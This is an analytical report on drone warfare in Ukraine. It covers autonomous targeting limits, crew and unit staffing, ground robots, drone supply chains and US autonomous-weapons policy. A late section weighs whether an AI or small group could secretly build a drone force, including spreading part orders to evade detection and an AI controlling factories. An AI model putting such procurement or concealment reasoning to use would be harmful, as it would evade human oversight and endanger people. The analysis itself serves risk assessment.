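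In *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026), Beskrestnov explained that jamming can throw these drones off target but cannot bring them down or redirect them. He said that under the standard program, a jammed drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while under another it strikes wherever it happens to be.

A drone that finds a new target by itself counts as an autonomous weapon, but crashing into the nearest building hardly counts as selecting a target. The Kyiv attacks are good evidence that Russia will use drones nobody can stop, but much weaker evidence that the drones' software can distinguish a barracks from a block of flats.

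Kryzhanivska cites a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using Kyiv as a testing range. He counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over the city in 48 hours of daylight attacks. He argues that the attacks help Russia calibrate optical guidance, and that residents' videos show it where the drones hit. Cameras work better by day, but a wish to frighten the population would also explain daytime attacks, and Luzghin thinks Russia intends both.

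Full autonomy may become routine first in air defence. Faster Russian drones can cut a Ukrainian mobile gun crew's time to react from about a minute to six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). The sky also has fewer objects that could be mistaken for a target than a street does, and shooting down a drone kills nobody on board. AI already helps some interceptors home in on their targets, but defending Kyiv still takes thousands of soldiers, including interceptor drone operators.

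This evidence makes it likely that drones have selected and attacked targets on their own in combat, but in small numbers and with unknown accuracy. Steckler wrote in August 2026 that every unmanned system still needs at least one pilot. A Molniya with no antenna seems to contradict this, unless the person who launches it counts as the pilot. A month later, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* said that AI still could not fully replace the operator. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will be operating on a battlefield within a few years.

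### Which limits better AI could remove

A drone's onboard computer has to be light, use little power and be cheap enough to lose. The best object-detection models that run on small devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler. Models that reason about a scene in words could in principle judge context better, but on a drone they take too long to reach a decision. Larger drones can carry a better computer and the battery to run it, but small ones will need more efficient chips and models, both of which are improving.

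Bad weather is a harder problem, because fog, rain, snow and smoke keep light from reaching the lens, and a better model cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. Thermal cameras and radar can see through some of this, but they have limits too, and they add weight and cost. A large drone can carry several kinds of sensor, but a cheap FPV drone can't.

Recognising decoys is mainly a software problem, although the enemy keeps changing the decoys. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake guns. In an American exercise, Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Software can sometimes spot a fake that fools the human eye, and developers retrain it as new tricks appear. Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to recognise a new type of drone. Until the retraining is finished, every drone with the same software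 is likely to make the same mistake.

Scarce data makes this worse. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has more than 500,000 hours of driving data from the places where its cars operate, but it still relies on people to help the cars remotely in difficult situations. No army has anything comparable for places where it has not yet fought. More data does not always help. When researchers trained self-driving cars on crashes, the cars learned to swerve so violently that they caused more crashes. Better AI would probably ease this limit the most, because a model that learns from fewer examples needs less footage of each new tank or landscape.

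Telling soldiers from civilians is difficult because video may not show who someone is or what they intend. One Ukrainian recognition system distinguishes infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars, but a minivan may carry ammunition or a family, and a man in uniform may be trying to surrender. Better models would interpret posture, movement and surroundings more accurately, but neither they nor a human pilot watching the same video could determine who is inside a closed vehicle without other information.

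Molfar and AIN argue that an error rate of 25% would not deter an attacker, because there are so many cheap drones. This is persuasive when the task is destroying targets. If 250 drones out of 1,000 hit the wrong thing, the other 750 may still stop an attack, and along much of the front nearly everything that moves is military. The same error rate would be disastrous for a machine guarding a crossroads in an occupied town, where most of the people passing are civilians and a mistake can lead obedient residents to resist.

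## How many people does an unmanned force still need?

Even a drone that chose its targets without error would need someone to bring it to the front, charge it and fit its warhead. About 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone programme, and an estimated 25,000 to 40,000 of them are active combat pilots, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*. That is one to just over two other people per pilot. The figures are rough and may not include drivers and mechanics who also do other work.

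### The crew of a single drone

An FPV drone usually has a crew of at least three, according to RSI Europe, a Lithuanian drone maker that also trains crews. The pilot flies the drone. The navigator watches its video and the video from a reconnaissance drone, tells the pilot where to go and usually leads the team. An explosives engineer fits the warhead and checks that everything works, which is often the most dangerous job because it means leaving cover. If a second drone relays the radio signal, someone has to fly it and look after its batteries. A crew that moves around also needs a driver. The reconnaissance drone has its own team of two or three, so five to eight people may be working to get one FPV drone to its target.

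RSI Europe sells training, so it has a reason to favour full crews, but other sources give similar numbers. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Stronger together* (2026). When the U.S. Marine Corps certified one expeditionary unit to use attack drones, it trained 11 payload specialists alongside 14 operators. In Ukraine, the Unmanned Systems Forces' job notice *FPV crew navigator* lists the same pay range that the service offers its FPV pilots.

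Bigger drones tend to have bigger crews. In Russia's elite Rubicon drone units, six people operate an Orlan-10 reconnaissance aircraft, and teams of eight operate a reconnaissance drone together with medium-range strike drones. Long-range attack drones also need people to plan their routes.

### What a whole drone unit looks like

A Rubicon detachment is about the size of a battalion, and its staffing plan shows how many people work behind the crews. The analyst Rob Lee and the Ukrainian drone operator Dmytro Putiata published the plan, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *What Russia's Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects* summarises it.

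| Part of the detachment | Authorised people | Teams or tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter FPV strike | 106 | 30 teams |
| Winged FPV strike | 72 | 16 teams |
| Reconnaissance and medium-range strike | 69 | 8 teams |
| Reconnaissance only | 35 | 8 teams |
| Radar, jamming and signals intelligence | 29 | 6 teams |
| Headquarters | 39 | Command |
| Support | 124 | Maintenance, ammunition, transport, communications, medical care |
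| Total | 474 | |

Only slightly more than half of these people belong to the units that carry out attacks. The detachment has almost nine people for each of the 54 strike teams. Maintenance alone takes 46 people.

Inside Unmanned Systems estimates that such a detachment at full strength could in theory launch more than 400 drones a day and hit more than 100 targets, assuming about 30% of attacks succeed. But Rubicon has only about 5,000 of its 9,000 authorised people, and reconnaissance may not find enough targets.

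Ukraine's army as a whole uses far fewer drones per person than a full Rubicon detachment would. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* puts Ukraine's average use at more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025. Spread over 80,000 people, that is about 2.5 drones each, whereas a full Rubicon detachment flying 400 a day would use about 25 per person. Part of the gap probably comes from Ukraine's instructors and from reconnaissance pilots, whose drones come back. Part of it reflects the difference between a plan and a real army, which runs short of drones and waits out bad weather.

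A busy FPV crew uses 10 to 15 drones a day, so six to eight crews could fly the roughly 2,500 drones that a Ukrainian brigade needs each month. At three to five people per crew, that is 18 to 40 people. The brigade would need more people so that crews could take turns to rest, as well as mechanics, drivers and reconnaissance teams.

Drone units still need fewer people than the infantry they replace. According to Ukrainian military sources cited in OSW's *Game of drones*, about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front that dozens of soldiers used to hold from trenches.

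### From the depot to the launch site

Getting a drone to the front is mostly manual work. Technicians check and modify new drones in workshops near the front, and they strip damaged ones for parts. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces fly more than 250 models, which makes this work harder than in an air force with only a few types of aircraft.

Drivers then take the drones forward. A Rubicon detachment has 46 all-terrain vehicles, more than two dozen motorcycles, and dozens of vans and pickup trucks. Few have armour, and the drivers rely on speed and not being seen.

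At the launch site, the crew sets up the antenna, prepares the batteries, fits the warhead and puts the drone where it can take off. Winged drones often need assembly and a catapult. An FPV drone flies once, but a bomber or reconnaissance drone comes back for a fresh battery, another load or a repair. Ukrainian teams also use heavy drones to fly sacks of ammunition, food and water to the trenches at night. These drones can make several trips, but soldiers load each sack.

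Drone pilots no longer have to be at the front. In Wittes, Jackie and Patja's *Drone Wars in Ukraine* (2026), a Lawfare podcast, an American veteran with the call sign Jackie says that for most drones in his Ukrainian unit, the Third Army Corps, a ground crew prepares the machine at the front and a pilot flies it from far away, possibly from Kyiv. Software could replace the pilot and the ground crew would hardly notice, since they already work with someone they never see.

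### One operator, many drones

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so one operator can direct many. The simplest kind of coordination only stops two weapons from attacking the same target. According to *Stronger together*, each of Russia's V2U drones has wings of a different colour and a place in the queue. If one drone sees the drone ahead of it miss, it attacks that target instead. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American software company, uses a much stricter definition, reported by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, under which every drone has all the information about the others and can make decisions without a leader, so the group has no single point of failure.

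RSI Europe says that flying six FPV drones at once now takes six full teams, or at least 18 people. If software let one pilot and one navigator direct all six drones, while six people still prepared them, the total would fall to eight. Each pilot would control six times as many drones, but the number of drones per crew member would be only 2.25 times as high. The gain would be larger if fewer people could arm the drones in advance.

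Swarms in combat have been small. Swarmer reported a success in September 2025 with one scout and two bombers under a single operator, and says it has tested groups of up to 25. Its technology has reportedly flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, though that total doesn't measure how many drones flew together. Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian company, sends drones to an area where they circle until the operator assigns them targets. A National Guard operator said Pasika had worked well against massed Russian assaults. Jackie says one pilot can now move ten drones.

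Officials are more cautious. In eNCA's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, the head of Ukraine's military AI centre told the news agency AFP that swarms were still being tested, and a deputy commander-in-chief said that existing projects were "not large-scale" but growing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, head of The Fourth Law, called swarms "totally overhyped" in the same article. His company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the word is "often overstated and overused", because many so-called swarms have only basic coordination. The Fourth Law mainly sells guidance for individual drones, so it has a reason to play down swarms, but it also lists them among its own long-term goals.

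The main obstacle to drone swarms is communication. The drones have to exchange data by radio, often through jamming, and the network becomes harder to maintain as the swarm grows. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) concluded that small teams of people and machines were more practical for now than autonomous swarms. In March 2026, some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years.

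### Ground robots as porters

Ground robots could take over some of the carrying, and in Ukraine this is already their main job. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). In November 2025, razomua.media reported, they completed fewer than 3,000. Units turned to robots because ordinary vehicles could no longer drive safely in the kill zone.

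The vast majority of these missions are simple supply runs. Even a small robot can carry several days' food, water and ammunition for a position. Jackie says most casualties used to occur when soldiers moved around to resupply one another. One brigade's commander told the Lowy Institute that robots handle 70% of its front-line supply. In EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), a battalion commander put the share at about 80% for the Third Army Corps. These units are known for using robots heavily, so the army's average is probably lower.

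Robots also evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, scout, and launch drones. Evacuation had become especially dangerous because, according to Jackie, Russian troops would let rescuers reach a wounded soldier, then attack them on the way back. A robot is lower and harder to see, and using one means fewer people have to make the trip.

The loss rate of ground robots is hard to establish. Some are lost on their first sortie, while others complete dozens. Ukraine's mission count comes from the army's points system, which logs successful missions, so it probably leaves out robots that Russian drones destroyed on the way. A rough comparison of missions with purchases suggests heavy losses or a lot of idle time. In spring, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said Ukraine would acquire 25,000 ground robots in the first half of 2026, twice as many as it bought in all of 2025 (Euromaidan Press,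 2026). If all of them arrived, October's missions amount to about 1.3 per robot. One Termit robot made 18 supply trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, so many of the others must have been destroyed, broken, in storage or still on order.

Figures for Russian ground robot losses conflict. Ukraine claims to have hit more than 4,000 in 2026, but the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 in late November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). A hit does not always destroy a robot, which may explain some of the difference. Neither number includes robots that got stuck or broke down and that soldiers had to retrieve or repair. Those cases matter most for a force without people, because a robot that throws a track is lost if nobody can reach it.

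Software has begun to replace the drivers. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian National Guard unit laser-scanned a route, built a three-dimensional map and let a robot drive almost 20 kilometres without anyone steering. The crew spent the journey watching for mines and Russian drones. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) describes a longer mission, which the manufacturer calls the first of its kind in the world. However, mapping a road in advance takes work, and shelling can change the road overnight.

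The journalist David Kirichenko, quoted by Euromaidan Press (2025), said that each ground robot mission "still needs a large team to manage everything". He said this before most of the growth in numbers, and crews have probably become more efficient since.

### Robots that fight on the ground

Armed robots do a small share of the work. They patrol roads between the two armies and help drive out Russian soldiers who slip through the line. One robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days, though it must have needed more ammunition and charged batteries. Another, the Droid TW-7.62, destroyed two waiting drones and then fired on infantry until they retreated, according to its manufacturer (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*).

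Assaults without infantry have had mixed results. In the attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, robots with machine guns fired on Russian positions while others laid and cleared mines, according to Defence Blog's *Robots replace infantry in Ukraine's Kharkiv offensive*. Later, Ukraine's Khartia Corps attacked a thick-walled building where Russian troops had hung nets over the windows to keep out drones. It sent robots carrying rockets and large explosive charges, one weighing more than 500 pounds, during a snowstorm that kept Russian drones away. The drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front, Deccan Herald reported.

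Russian drones defeated a much larger attempt in the autumn of 2026. Russian sources said that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons, against positions near Lyman (Defense Express, *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*). Axe (2026) argues in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the setback will not matter much because Ukraine is building such robots by the tens of thousands. That may be true for Ukraine's army, but more robots will not help if they remain slow and visible where there are many FPV drones.

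Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, is more optimistic. He has said that units using ground robots well could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer. These figures exclude the people who prepare and repair the robots.

### Legs and hands

Robots with wheels or tracks struggle to climb stairs or cross rubble, so armies are trying robots with legs. In May 2024 Chinese troops on exercise in Cambodia showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back, and later that year a British supplier demonstrated four-legged scouts to Ukrainian soldiers. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. The American start-up Foundation reportedly sent two to Ukraine for trials in early 2026. Demonstrations like these show little about how long such a machine would last in mud or how often somebody would have to pick it up.

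A humanoid robot's hands matter more than its legs for reducing the number of people a force needs. A humanoid that could change a battery, fit a warhead and free a jammed wheel would take over work that no drone or wheeled robot can do, and it could do much of that work in a workshop away from the fighting.

### Which jobs software could take over

Pilots, navigators and analysts look easiest to replace, because most of their work is already done on a screen. Route planning and logging results look similarly easy to automate. Driving is harder, although automating supply runs along a mapped route is feasible. Charging and launching could be automated if every drone used the same battery and took off from the same kind of box, but a fleet of 250 models is far from that standardized.

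Repair and recovery look hardest to automate. A mechanic meets a different fault each time, often on an improvised machine with parts from several suppliers, and recovering a robot stuck in a crater means working where an attack is most likely. Handling explosives is more repetitive, but a mistake can destroy the whole stock and the machine handling it.

Removing only the pilots would therefore save few people. A Rubicon detachment has 474 people, including 54 strike teams. If each team has one pilot, replacing the pilots with software would cut the detachment to 420 people, a reduction of 11%. Better guidance could save more labour indirectly. Raising the success rate from 30% to 70% would more than halve the number of drones that crews carry, charge and arm for each successful strike.

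A force designed from the start to need few people could cut staffing further. Factories could deliver drones already armed and sealed in launch containers, and longer-range models could take off far behind the front, where trucks can drive safely. This would move much of the work to factories and depots, where automation is easier, though each drone would cost more. Ukraine's crews are so large partly because its drones began as cheap hobby aircraft that soldiers adapted by hand. Their size is therefore a poor guide to the minimum, but it does show how existing forces are staffed. Without pilots, Ukraine's drone programme would still have 40,000 to 55,000 people, and many of them could ground its drones by refusing to work.

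## What does it take to build drones by the million?

The people who prepare Ukraine's drones depend on factories, many of them in China. An FPV drone consists of a frame, four electric motors, a battery, a camera, a radio, a circuit board that keeps it level, and an explosive charge. All of these parts except the explosive also sell in large civilian markets, such as those for electric cars, phones and farm machinery. This keeps the drones cheap but makes them dependent on China, which dominates those markets. *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, estimates that China supplies about 80% of the world's multi-rotor drones and their parts.

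### The parts of a cheap drone

A dedicated hobbyist can build a drone motor by hand. Allan Evans, who runs the American parts company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 that are all alike, testing them and keeping the price down. Chinese manufacturers have had thirty years to learn how to do this. War on the Rocks' *Mapping America's Domestic Drone Supply Chain* (2026) counted 16 American motor and rotor makers that meet, or claim to meet, US government rules. Each motor also contains small neodymium-iron-boron magnets, very few of which come from outside China.

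Drone batteries use the same kind of lithium-ion cells as electric cars. The supply chain for these cells is most concentrated in refining, where China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite for battery anodes, according to CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War*. In late 2024 China cut off battery supplies to the American drone maker Skydio because of the company's cooperation with Taiwan. Skydio had to ration batteries, CEPA reports.

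The circuit board, or flight controller, turns the pilot's commands into motor speeds and runs on older, cheaper types of chip. A Chinese company, SpeedyBee, dominated the Ukrainian market until Ukrainian firms began assembling their own boards, some of which use similar chips. STMicroelectronics, the European company whose processors one professional called the industry standard, has expanded production in China to keep its costs down. A plant for these older chips costs about 20% more to run in Taiwan than in China. The United States and its allies still dominate the more powerful processors used for target recognition, according to Steckler, but some Russian FPV drones use the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese computer, instead.

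Daylight cameras are fairly easy to buy outside China, though at a higher price, because companies such as Sony make the sensors. Thermal cameras are harder to replace. Their lenses use germanium, a metal whose supply China dominates. Zaikin (2026), a defence consultant, cites industry sources who estimate that shipments of infrared sensors to the United States fell by 60% after China tightened its controls in June 2025. The price of a module rose from roughly $400 to more than $1,500. The most advanced infrared detectors come from a few Western plants that would take years to expand.

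Ukraine already makes most of its own drone radios, but its fibre-optic drones depend on China. According to OSW, China supplies about 90% of the fibre on the Ukrainian market.

Drone frames are usually carbon fibre. The world made nearly 150,000 tonnes of it in 2025, and CSIS warns that manufacturers cannot increase production quickly. This matters most for aircraft-grade fibre, but a drone that flies once can use a lower grade, or plastic.

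Military explosives come from a limited number of licensed plants, and drone makers compete with the makers of shells and bombs for the supply. CSIS notes that losing a single precursor chemical can halt production of a whole class of drones.

A new supplier does not help immediately even after its factory opens. Manufacturers told Zaikin that the American military takes 18 to 24 months to qualify a new component.

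### China's share of the magnets

RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a 2026 guest commentary by Andreas Urbanski, says China makes 90–98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and in the actuators that move robots' joints. That range covers finished magnets, not ore or refined metal.

According to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, in 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined 91% of them and made 94% of sintered magnets, strong magnets formed by pressing and baking metal powder. In 2005 it made only about half of these magnets.

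New mines alone would therefore not solve the problem. The IEA calculates that existing operations outside China, including their planned expansions, would meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined material in 2035, but only a quarter of demand for refined material and well under a fifth for magnets. Few companies outside China sell the necessary machinery, and it can take several years to arrive. A $1.25 billion magnet plant that MP Materials is building in Texas will not reach full capacity until 2028. Refining has started to spread beyond China, whose share fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News, and could drop to 70% by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule.

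China used this position in April 2025, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Exports fell sharply for two months, and some carmakers abroad temporarily shut factories. In October China added five more elements and extended its controls to foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October measures a month later as part of a deal with Washington, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026).

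The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers add to high-performance magnets. China also still bans exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. China has paused only its wider restrictions on selling gallium, germanium and graphite to the United States, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

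### Why Ukraine could scale so quickly

Ukraine could buy the parts, so it did not have to build this supply chain. Small groups were already adapting farm and hobby drones before the full-scale invasion. Their designs were modular, so a workshop could fit a different radio or camera without redesigning the aircraft. When the army ran short of equipment in 2022, volunteers raised money and assembled drones at home.

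According to OSW, Ukraine registered 41 new aircraft makers in 2022, 132 in 2023 and 183 in 2024, and drones accounted for almost all of the growth. The industry lost more than 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion but made a profit of over 13.8 billion in 2024. The state became the main customer, and its 2025 budget set aside 775 billion hryvnias (about $18.5 billion) for Ukrainian-made drones.

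Soldiers could tell a manufacturer within days what had failed. Steckler reports that Ukraine cut testing and approval of an uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. When he asked a soldier about the risk of fielding bad equipment, the soldier replied, "we simply stop using it". That approach works for a $500 drone but not for a fighter aircraft. Since June 2025, brigades in the most important sectors have been able to order FPV drones directly from approved makers through an online platform.

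Small workshops make drones of uneven quality. Ukraine's government introduced certification rules in December 2024 to deal with this, but the rules slowed purchases and created openings for corruption. But scattered production is hard to bomb, and Russia has not stopped it despite years of missile and drone attacks on Ukraine.

### How far Ukraine has replaced Chinese parts

In 2022 Ukraine relied almost entirely on Chinese components for its military drones. According to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*, Ukraine has since reduced this dependence drastically, but some essential parts are still hard to replace at the necessary scale and cost.

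Progress has been fastest with radios. Ukrainian manufacturers met 70% of the need for control links and 55% of the need for analogue video transmitters, according to Snake Island Institute figures cited by Euromaidan Press. They made 25% of the flight controllers for domestic FPV drones, but only 14% of the electric motors and thermal cameras.

Even these percentages probably overstate Ukraine's independence, because a motor assembled in Ukraine can contain Chinese magnets. For overall dependence on China, Zaikin quotes an official industry figure of 38% and a figure of 85% from TAF Industries, one of the largest Ukrainian drone makers. TAF may have traced parts further back through the supply chain, though Zaikin does not explain the difference. Only 5% of the companies in Ukraine's defence industry council use no Chinese components. In August 2026, CNA's *Europe's race to arm Ukraine exposes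 how hard it is to build* reported that Kyiv had secured an exemption from European Union rules so that it could keep buying Chinese components.

OSW thinks China is unlikely to stop Ukraine's drone production by refusing to sell to Ukraine. Most Chinese drones and parts reach Ukraine through other countries, and Polish drone exports to Ukraine grew from €139 million in 2023 to €482 million in 2024. To close this route, China would have to restrict sales to most of Europe.

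### Why the United States makes so few

Bloomberg's figure of about 100,000 American combat drones a year is roughly what Ukraine makes in four or five days, if Firsov's estimate is right. Zaikin cites an industry association's estimate that roughly 500 American drone companies together make fewer than 100,000 drones a year, and Tollast puts the combined output of three leading makers at about 48,000 in mid-2025.

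US rules bar American weapons makers from using many of the Chinese parts that make Ukrainian drones cheap. One manufacturer quoted by Steckler says this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Published prices suggest a smaller difference. In 2025, a flight controller and speed controller that met American rules cost about $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70. The US Army's 2026 budget request priced a pack of six FPV drones, with a controller and goggles, at $34,846, or about $5,800 per drone. That is nearly twelve times the price of a $500 Ukrainian drone, though the Ukrainian price usually excludes the goggles and controller.

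American labour costs more too. Kyiv Engineering Corps, a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

For years, American companies also had little reason to build large factories because demand was low. In 2025 the US military ordered 10,000 small drones, about as many as Ukraine uses in a day. Orders have since grown, but deliveries have lagged. Of 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative, fewer than 3,000 had arrived by mid-2026, according to Urbanski's commentary. The Cipher Brief describes manufacturers competing for scarce approved parts, while newer rules require even non-critical parts to be American-made. From 2028, the Pentagon will also be barred from buying Chinese battery materials.

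Much of this gap comes from policy, so a government could close part of it quickly by dropping the rules. Steckler expects a total war against an equally strong enemy to reduce most barriers, but says that even plenty of money could not solve some industrial problems overnight. If that enemy were China, the United States would lose access to Chinese parts when it needed them, and it has no substitutes ready at the necessary scale.

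### Parts for ten million drones

Ten million four-motor drones would need 40 million motors. Ukraine and Russia already seem to use more than that, since the estimates of 8–9 million Ukrainian and more than 7 million Russian FPV drones in 2026 imply at least 60 million motors.

CSIS estimates that each small motor contains 5 to 15 grams of magnet, so 40 million motors would need 200 to 600 tonnes. That is at most 0.25% of China's capacity, which exceeds 240,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets a year, but 10–30% of the 2,000 tonnes that Tollast expected Europe to make in 2025. Carmakers want most of Europe's output.

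The other quantities in the table depend on the assumption that each drone has a twelve-cell, 180 watt-hour battery, 300 grams of carbon fibre and a kilogram of explosive. They also depend on one in four drones having a thermal camera and one in four trailing 15 kilometres of optical fibre.

| Input | Needed for ten million drones | For comparison | How scarce it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | 200–600 tonnes | At most 0.25% of Chinese capacity | Trivial with Chinese supply, scarce without it |
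| Battery cells | 120 million, holding 1.8 gigawatt-hours | Batteries of about 30,000 electric cars | Trivial with Chinese supply |
| Flight-control processors | 10 million or more | Tens of billions of simple processors made each year | Trivial |
| Carbon fibre | 3,000 tonnes | 2% of world output in 2025 | Noticeable, but plastic can replace some of it |
| Optical fibre | 37.5 million kilometres | Around 7% of world output | Tight |
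| Thermal cameras | 2.5 million | $1 billion at $400 each, $3.75 billion at $1,500 | Scarce |
| Explosive | 10,000 tonnes | About a million large artillery shells | Hard to find quickly |

Ten million drones would use only a small share of the supply of most of these inputs. At $500 each, they would cost about $5 billion, not counting thermal cameras and fibre. If Chinese magnets cost $100 a kilogram, the magnets in each drone would cost $2 to $6. One expert told Tollast that non-Chinese magnets would cost ten times as much, which would add $18 to $54 per drone. An army could afford that, but new suppliers might need several years to deliver enough.

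A government could also buy its magnets in advance. The IEA estimates a net operating cost of about $200 million for all countries outside China combined to stockpile a year's imports of rare-earth materials and magnets.

Urbanski repeats a much bolder, widely cited estimate that China's civilian drone factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year. By the same arithmetic, these would need 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes of magnets, or 8–25% of China's capacity, which is possible if other industries went without. They would also need about a million tonnes of explosive, roughly the amount in 100 million large shells. China might be able to build that many small drones, but arming them all in a year is much less believable.

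### Engines, missiles and larger aircraft

Small electric drones cannot reach a city hundreds of kilometres away. Long-range drones need larger airframes and petrol or jet engines, which fewer companies make. Russia has nevertheless built them in large numbers, and fired more than 50,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025. Chinese firms helped by shipping engines directly to the maker of one Russian model, the Garpiya, according to a Reuters investigation that Zaikin cites.

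Demand unrelated to war can make engines scarce. An executive at Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that makes uncrewed ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders are competing for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who buy the same engines for their generators. Some electronic parts for motors have only two or three suppliers in the world.

Simple long-range drones can still enter combat soon after a contract is signed. SpektreWorks, an American firm with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a contract in summer 2025 to build LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian Shahed. LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later. The contract was worth only $30 million, and Steckler says it is unclear how many drones the company can make.

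Missiles are much slower to replace because they need rocket motors, precision castings and sophisticated seekers from specialised plants. The United States used about half of its Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran, and Urbanski estimates that replacing them will take four to five years. Large uncrewed aircraft can take even longer to enter service. The US Navy ordered the Fire Scout helicopter drone in 2012 and flew it within about a year, but did not clear it for operations until 2019.

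A new robot force could therefore acquire short-range firepower much sooner than the means to shoot down aircraft or strike well-defended targets far away.

### What other people would notice

Lee argued that a secret military build-up would fail because officials, recruits or neighbours would notice it. Parts for small drones are a hard case for this argument. A buyer could spread orders for 600 tonnes of magnets or 120 million battery cells among many companies that also make scooters, power tools and toys, which would make the pattern hard for regulators to see. In a US government survey of about 200 companies that make circuit boards, 44% could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese plants. CSIS says that even the Pentagon cannot see many of the critical suppliers below its main contractors.

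Investigators can trace parts after an attack. Ukraine records the serial numbers of components from the wreckage of Russian jet-powered drones (*Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components*, The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). Tracing helps with sanctions, but it can't reveal a stockpile before anyone uses it.

Other purchases would be harder to hide. Explosives need licences, guarded storage and special transport, and 10,000 tonnes would attract attention almost anywhere. China already requires licences for several materials used in advanced magnets and sensors. An unknown company buying millions of thermal cameras would quickly become one of the industry's largest customers.

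Assembly also takes people. If one worker could assemble ten drones a day, ten million a year would need about 4,000 workers, before counting anyone who tests, packs or guards the drones. A company could tell the workers that the drones were for farms or deliveries, at least until somebody fitted the warheads. A defender also can't count on workers quitting once they learn the truth, because some may not be free to leave. Steckler reports that Russia has coerced young African women into assembling drones.

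Ukraine builds drones in workshops hidden from Russia, but Ukrainian officials, suppliers and neighbours know about many of them and want them to succeed. These workshops therefore do not show that an AI or a small group acting against its own government could build drones in secret, since it would have to hide the work from all of these people too. A government building a robot force for its own army would not need to hide it from them.

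China has the most power to cut off a drone builder's supplies, by withholding magnets, battery materials and cheap motors. The United States and its allies have some power over the supply of advanced processors. A cut-off works slowly against a buyer with a large stockpile and barely works against one who can buy through third countries. It would hurt most in a long war, when an army has to replace thousands of drones a day. It would not hinder a force that the Chinese government was building itself, or an AI that had gained control of factories in China.

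## How soon will armed forces let machines use force without an operator?

A government with plenty of drones and working target recognition still has to decide whether to let the drones attack without an operator. A desperate government might allow this before the technology is reliable, while a cautious one might refuse long after it works. The United States has published the most about its rules and plans.

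### What American policy permits

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, its main policy on them, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls this wording deliberately loose, because people can disagree about what is appropriate. A commander who sends a weapon to search one valley for one hour has arguably exercised judgment, even without seeing what it attacks.

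The directive mostly regulates how such weapons reach the troops. Senior officials have to review most of them. The main safeguards, which Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, listed in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, require a weapon to work as intended, stay within a geographical limit, allow people to stop it and withstand an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. Officials can waive some requirements, and Congress's defence act for 2026 includes a section on notification of waivers (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

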